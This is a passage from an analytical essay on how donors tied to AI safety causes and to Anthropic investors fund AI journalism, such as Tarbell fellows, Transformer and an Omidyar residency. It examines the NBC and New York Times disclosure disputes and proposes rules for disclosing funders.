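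Dependence on Tarbell for work is easier to trace. In its 2025 appeal on Manifund, Tarbell said that 42% of full-time fellowship alumni had gone on to journalism jobs at leading outlets. The others were freelancing, had taken a Tarbell-funded extra year at their host newsroom, or had left journalism for other work. Freelancers can apply to Tarbell for reporting grants, and one of its residencies for senior journalists led to a permanent job running Transformer. For some of these people, Tarbell may be the most likely source of next year's income.

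Fellows also face pressure not to push a cause. A fellow who wants a staff job at Bloomberg has to impress its editors, and a reputation for advocacy would not help. For the fellows with the best prospects, this pressure is probably a stronger protection than any written rule.

### What the published work can tell us

Tani noted that fellows have written critically about both OpenAI and Anthropic, and sometimes positively about AI. The Washington Examiner described two articles by the fellow at the South China Morning Post, published a few days apart. The first was about a Chinese technology firm that said AI had made its research more efficient, and the second covered a study suggesting that flattery from AI models could harm mental health.

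The stories critical of Anthropic are evidence against the theory that donors with Anthropic shares fund journalism to protect the company. They are much weaker evidence against ideological influence, because a donor who fears advanced AI has reason to want every company building it investigated, including Anthropic. A harder test would be to count stories that embarrass AI safety groups or their donors, or that conclude a feared danger is overblown, which neither Tani nor the Examiner did.

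Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made the best case for the fellows' quality in his comment on Tarbell's Manifund appeal. He wrote that they had read the paper before interviewing him, that their articles usually had far fewer factual errors than he was used to, and that they pressed him on the limits of his work. He added that he was not praising them for representing his opinion.

Hobbhahn is hardly an independent judge, since he is both a source for these reporters and a donor to Tarbell. However, he is well placed to spot mistakes about his own research, and his account suggests that the training has some journalistic value. But his praise for an article's accuracy doesn't show whether the editor would have run a story about an AI safety experiment without Tarbell's money.

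### Transformer

Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Tarbell's own newsletter, Transformer, according to the newsletter's *Editorial standards and ethics*. Under that policy, funders do not select or review stories, and the newsletter is also editorially independent of Tarbell. But Transformer has no outside editor to enforce its independence, as NBC's editors can for a fellow.

The newsletter is open about its core views, which are that there is a "non-negligible chance" that transformative AI is close, and some chance that it would bring severe risks to society. It covers AI "through that lens" and says it wants debate on everything else. Two editions offer some evidence of that debate. One, headed by Hashim's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, included an opinion article arguing that holding AI companies liable for how chatbots handle mental health could leave users worse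 off. Another, Hashim's *We’re all behind The Curve*, carried an article by Alex Bores, a New York legislator, supporting his own AI safety bill.

On November 9, 2026, Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, called for Jensen Huang to resign as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the AI industry runs on. Huang had admitted to an affair, which Hashim wrote was widely thought to be with a former executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer. In *Jensen Huang should resign*, Hashim (2026) argued that Huang appeared to have misled employees, investors and the public by saying that his dealings with her were normal and related to Megaspeed. Hashim also cited Nvidia's code of conduct, under which employees should avoid conflicts of interest, including those from personal relationships. Near the end, he mentioned Nvidia's opposition to export controls on chips, a policy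 that many people in the AI safety movement support.

*Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Huang resigned three days later. Critics then connected the editorial to Transformer's funding. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 did so in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), which relayed a report by the US website ZeroHedge. The Chinese article also said that Nvidia's board reappointed Huang on November 23.

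The editorial's timing is poor evidence that a funder was involved. Leaks about the affair had been appearing for weeks, Nvidia's board had announced an investigation the day before, and Hashim thought the board might keep Huang. Any business columnist could have reached the same conclusion from the same facts. A more reasonable complaint is that a publication whose main funder also pays for AI advocacy was trying to remove the head of the industry's most important supplier, and that readers might want to know this. Transformer promises a disclosure only when it reports on its funders or interviews someone who works for one, so its policy did not require a disclosure here.

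### How to find out

Foundations have given $11 billion to nonprofit journalism organisations worldwide since 2009, according to Media Impact Funders figures cited by the Columbia Journalism Review. *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), by Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright, drew on interviews with people at foundations and at nonprofit outlets that cover international news. It found little direct interference with stories, but the money encouraged journalists to produce longer pieces, outside the daily news agenda, on subjects that broadly matched the priorities of the most active foundations.

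The documents suggest roughly the same of Tarbell, but the comparison is limited because interviews rely on people's accounts of their own independence, and small nonprofit outlets depend on foundations far more than Bloomberg does.

No study seems to have measured whether philanthropic money changes coverage of AI. A first study could compare fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same beat, in the same newsroom and the same months. Researchers would remove bylines and funding notes, then have coders who didn't know which stories were by fellows record the subject, the people quoted, and whether anyone in the story disputed the risk. If each of the 16 fellows in the 2025 class wrote one story a week for nine months, they would produce about 600 stories. But with only 16 fellows, one who wrote a lot on an unusual assignment could make the funding appear to have an effect.

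Comparing reporters on the same beat would also miss the money's effect on whether the beat exists, since a newsroom might have an AI safety beat only because Tarbell offered it a free reporter. To measure that effect, researchers would need to count all of a newsroom's AI stories before and after a fellow arrived, and do the same for similar newsrooms that never had one. Comparing each fellow's work before and after the training would help separate the effect of the training from that of Tarbell's selection of fellows. To find out whether Tarbell screens out sceptics, researchers would need its records on the applicants it rejected before any newsroom saw them.

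## What should readers be told about who paid?

Even a newsroom with a perfect firewall has to decide what to tell readers about who funded a story. Existing standards mostly assume that a donor gives directly to a newsroom. They are much vaguer about money that first passes through Tarbell or another intermediary, as funding for AI coverage often does.

### What the existing rules require

The Society of Professional Journalists, a US association, sets the broadest rule in its code of ethics: journalists should avoid conflicts of interest, real or perceived, and disclose the ones they cannot avoid. The code is voluntary and doesn't set a minimum sum for disclosure or specify where a disclosure should appear.

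The Institute for Nonprofit News requires its members, which are nonprofit newsrooms, to publish the names of donors who give $5,000 or more in a year. The Center for Public Integrity's *Gift Acceptance Policy* sets a much lower threshold of $250. It also requires the newsroom to disclose its relationship with a funder when a story mentions that funder. When a gift comes through a donor-advised fund, which is a charitable account that a third party administers, the center tries to name the person behind the gift as well as the fund.

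*Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors*, guidance from Ethics and Journalism, a New York University programme, recommends ending every article with a standing note that says the newsroom takes donations and summarises or links to its independence policy. Like the center, the programme also wants newsrooms to tell readers when a story mentions a donor.

These rules produce different kinds of disclosure. A donor list on a website helps only readers who look for it. A line on the article reaches anyone who reads that far, but "the Tarbell Center supports this reporter" means little to someone who has never heard of Tarbell. A fuller line would also name the relevant donor behind the intermediary, but only the center's provision for donor-advised funds clearly requires this.

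Many newsrooms have no written policy on disclosing funders. In a 2023 survey described in the Columbia Journalism Review's *For Nonprofit Newsrooms, Ethical Funding Is Essential*, 68% of 293 nonprofit news operations had one, but 72% of 138 for-profit newsrooms that had accepted grants did not. Tarbell often places fellows in for-profit newsrooms, such as Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge, where these policies are less common.

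### NBC News and the OpenAI subpoenas

On October 15, 2025, NBC News published *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, an article by its Tarbell fellow. According to an extract, OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, and they described the subpoenas as overly broad and a form of intimidation. OpenAI had issued them as part of its court fight with Elon Musk and suggested that the groups were connected to him.

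The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the article, had given money to Tarbell. Tani reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about this, and NBC "quietly appended a disclosure". According to the Washington Examiner, NBC disclosed that Tarbell paid the fellow's salary and that the institute partly funded Tarbell.

As Tani described it, OpenAI complained about who had paid for the story but did not dispute the reporting. OpenAI declined to comment to him. Crosson, Tarbell's director, said it was "telling" that the company was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. He has a point about the findings, but OpenAI was also right to complain about the missing disclosure. The article presented the institute as one of the targets of OpenAI's legal tactics, and readers deserved to know that the institute had helped fund the reporter's sponsor.

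The institute gave $150,000, about 0.6% of the roughly $26 million in Tarbell's recorded grants up to September 2026. Its share was probably larger when the article appeared, and would have been 2 or 3% if Coefficient Giving's two unexplained grants came after it.

The Future of Life Institute also earmarked its money for Tarbell's reporting grants, which go to established journalists, whereas the NBC reporter was on the fellowship. That weakens the suggestion that the institute paid for the article, though a donation to one programme can free up money for another. NBC's wording was accurate, but readers couldn't use it to tell a 1% donor from a 50% donor.

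It is hard to say which standard NBC broke. Tarbell already listed the institute among its donors. The Center for Public Integrity's rule, read literally, would have required NBC to disclose the tie only if the article had mentioned NBC's own funder, Tarbell. The institute funded NBC only indirectly, through Tarbell. Only the Society of Professional Journalists' rule on perceived conflicts plainly covers the case, and it leaves the wording to the newsroom. Transformer's disclosure rule might have worked better, because it applies to the newsletter's funders and the policy refers readers to Tarbell's donor list to identify them.

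Readers who had seen the first version would not know that NBC had added the line, and a disclosure that appears after a complaint looks like an admission. PBS, the US public broadcaster, had a more expensive version of this problem in 2013. Its New York station, WNET, had taken $3.5 million from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation for a series on public pensions without telling viewers. John Arnold was a billionaire who had been involved in pension reform. The station denied that the foundation had directed its reporting, but it returned the money within three months of the first episode to remove any perception of influence, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

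### Jasmine Sun's essay on Anthropic

A year after the NBC article, a similar argument arose over The New York Times, this time about a past payment. On November 17, 2026, the paper announced that it had hired Jasmine Sun to write for its opinion section, including a weekly AI newsletter. The next day, as Anthropic priced its shares for its stock market listing, the Times published her essay on what the company's employees believe. According to 凤凰网, the US website ZeroHedge then reported that she had received money from an Anthropic investor and that the essay did not disclose it.

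The funder's documents confirm most of the financial facts. Omidyar Network (2026), the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, named Sun in January as one of nine reporters in residence. *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, the organisation's job listing, offered each resident $8,000 a month from mid-January to mid-July plus $2,000 for travel, or $50,000 in all. Residents would aim to publish about one piece a month and check in with Omidyar Network's staff roughly twice a month. Omidyar Network would have no editorial control.

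Omidyar also bought Anthropic shares from FTX's bankruptcy estate in 2024. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that Omidyar and two other foundations paid $7.5 million for just under 250,000 shares, and that Omidyar paid $1.5 million of this. That is about $30 a share, so the figure of just under 50,000 shares in Omidyar Network (2024) must be Omidyar's alone, although the sentence it appears in seems to include the other two foundations.

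ZeroHedge's valuation is less certain. The site said the stake was worth more than $55 million when trading opened, but 50,000 shares would be worth only about $4 million at the offer price of $83. The higher figure could be right if Omidyar has bought more shares, or if Anthropic has split its shares since 2024, which is likely for a company that has grown so much.

The claim that the essay carried no disclosure comes from ZeroHedge, whose report contained no response from the Times. It is unclear whether the paper or Sun has answered since. Nobody has reported evidence that Omidyar interfered with the essay, and Omidyar says its residents have full editorial control.

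Sun lists the residency among her newsletter's supporters on her website, where she also says that she works without outside editorial oversight and belongs to no "camp" in the AI debate. But a Times reader would have had to visit that website to learn about the funding. *NYTimes* (Strom, 2026), an article published on the conservative site Hot Air, overstated the connection by calling the money "Anthropic Funding" in its headline. The money came from Omidyar, an Anthropic shareholder that bought its 2024 shares from FTX's estate rather than from Anthropic.

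There is still a good case for a disclosure. The residency had ended only four months earlier, and Sun's assigned subject, the communities, values and subcultures of the AI industry, was similar to that of her essay. Judging by its headline, the essay drew on a year of conversations with Anthropic's employees. Given the dates, at least some of those conversations probably took place during the residency, but this does not show that Omidyar paid for any of the work on the essay.

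Omidyar had also taken a public position on the essay's subject. In 2024 it praised Anthropic's commitment to safety and said it hoped that shareholders like itself would help protect the company's mission. The essay asked whether that mission could survive the stock market listing. Omidyar therefore had both money and reputation at stake in the answer, and a one-sentence disclosure would have let readers take both into account. The Times already routinely mentions in articles about OpenAI that it sued the company in 2023.

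The Guardian had faced the same problem with the same donor months earlier. In February 2026 it launched "Reworked", an Omidyar-supported series about AI and work, without mentioning the Anthropic shares. It later added a note about them without giving the size of the holding, according to *The Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest*, an article by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service. The article quoted critics who attacked "far-left billionaires" in general, but their complaint about the missing note was reasonable.

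Sun also had a grant from Tarbell. Crosson said that the grant had paid for an August story on data centres, not for the Times essay, and that the August story disclosed it. Disclosing a grant in the story it paid for is straightforward, but it's harder to decide how long a reporter should keep mentioning it in other work.

### Disclosing a tie or avoiding the subject

Casey Newton, who co-hosts "Machine Gods", has a closer and more lasting tie to Anthropic. His fiancé works there, and Newton routinely discloses this when he covers AI. Regular readers and listeners will almost certainly notice the disclosure, which isn't true of most donor lists.

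Transformer has stricter rules. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly, but may write about its competitors or the wider industry with a disclosure. That rule would presumably apply to Newton if he wrote for Transformer, yet Tarbell, which publishes Transformer, is helping to pay for his show.

This is less inconsistent than it looks, because Tarbell would breach the editorial firewall it promises to keep if it told the hosts which companies they could discuss. And a show about AI could hardly leave out Anthropic. Disclosure is the practical choice, but Newton now has two ties to disclose, because Tarbell's money can also be traced to an early Anthropic investor.

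### How long and how far back

None of the journalism standards above specifies how long reporters should keep disclosing a past grant. Medical journals have a workable rule. On the standard disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, authors list support for the work itself with no time limit, and other relevant payments from the past 36 months. Under that rule, Sun would mention Omidyar in articles about Anthropic until mid-2029. Three years may be too long for a freelancer with a dozen small grants, and one year would be easier to manage. Either would be better than leaving reporters to judge when a grant no longer influences them.

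How far up the chain of donors a disclosure should go is harder to say. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calculates that OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years, including money that reached them through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. He discloses in the same sentence that both have been his consulting clients. If that money is OpenAI's, as Tofel's arithmetic assumes, naming only the intermediary is not enough. A newsroom that runs a story about OpenAI and credits only "the Lenfest Institute" for its AI engineer has left out the important name. A newsroom that credits only Tarbell has made the same kind of omission.

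Tofel has long resisted vetting donors for their politics. When he ran ProPublica's business side, he would have accepted money from the Koch family's conservative network if it had offered any. His position is defensible, partly because a list of banned donors would raise doubts about whether the newsroom could cover those donors fairly. But a newsroom that will take money from almost anyone has more reason to be careful about disclosing it.

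Disclosure can sensibly stop at the first donor who appears in the story or has a clear stake in its subject, because nobody can trace every dollar to its origin and few readers would want the result. For the NBC article, that means naming the Future of Life Institute as well as Tarbell. A Tarbell fellow's article about Anthropic should mention Moskovitz's early investment in the company, while one about cheating in schools could name only Tarbell.

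The same test should apply to owners. The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, complains that coverage of data centres often doesn't make clear that the news outlet's owner is Amazon's largest shareholder. It evidently means Jeff Bezos, who owns the Washington Post. His stake in Amazon is far larger than any holding that critics of Tarbell or Omidyar have complained about.

### Do small sums count?

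Newsrooms disagree about how large a gift must be before they name the donor. The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit newsroom, names everyone who gives $1,000 or more, and it recently turned down $50,000 from a donor who wanted to stay anonymous. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism refuses anonymous gifts only above $10,000. Its donor list gives only broad ranges, even for the Future of Life Institute. The range kept little private in that case, because the institute had published the exact amount of its gift on its own website in February 2025.

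A minimum amount makes sense for a list of donors, but not for a disclosure on a story. If an article is about a donor, even $5,000 is worth mentioning, and giving the amount lets readers decide whether it is trivial. How much a payment matters also depends on who receives it. Tarbell could lose $150,000 and keep operating. Omidyar describes its $50,000 residency as a way to help freelancers "make ends meet", so the smaller sum probably matters more to the person receiving it.

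### Does disclosure earn trust?

Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results, and none seems to have tested a funding line on an AI story. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, is the best-known warning. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers whose pay depended on accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when the guess was too high suggested about $20, and about $24 if the guesser knew about their incentive. Guessers who knew did not discount the advice nearly enough, and they guessed about $18, compared with $17 for those who didn't know.

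Disclosure led the advisers to give worse advice and barely helped the people they advised. The comparison with journalism is loose, since editors check a reporter's work and nobody has shown that Tarbell's payments depend on a story's slant. But a reader who learns that the Future of Life Institute funded Tarbell, like the guessers, doesn't know how much to discount its stories.

Many readers never notice a label. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people an advertisement written to look like a news article and labelled in various ways. Only 17 recognised it as advertising. In a second experiment, which tracked 60 people's eye movements, 90% noticed a label in the middle of the page, compared with 60% for one at the bottom and 40% for one at the top. People who recognised the advertisement generally thought less of it.

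Explaining how journalists work, however, can increase trust. The University of Texas's Center for Media Engagement tested a box that told readers why and how a newsroom had reported a story, and readers who saw it rated the newsroom higher on most measures of trust. A funding disclosure is less flattering than a box about careful reporting, so it may not have the same effect.

A newsroom should disclose who paid even if doing so reduces readers' trust, because disclosure is meant to help readers judge the story, and sometimes they should trust a story less. Leaving it out is also risky. In the NBC case, OpenAI shifted attention from its subpoenas to the reporter's salary, which would have been harder if the story had included the disclosure from the first day.

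### A line for the NBC story

NBC could have published something like this:

> The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, pays this reporter's salary. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in this story, has given Tarbell $150,000 for a separate grants programme. Tarbell's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, has also funded the institute.

The last sentence uses Coefficient Giving's name at the time and relies on the Washington Examiner's report that the foundation funded the institute. It belongs in the note because the foundation gave Tarbell far more money than the institute did and also had a connection to a group in the story. Some editors would cut it because they consider that connection too indirect. The eye-tracking results suggest putting the whole note in the middle of the article, ideally next to the first mention of the institute.
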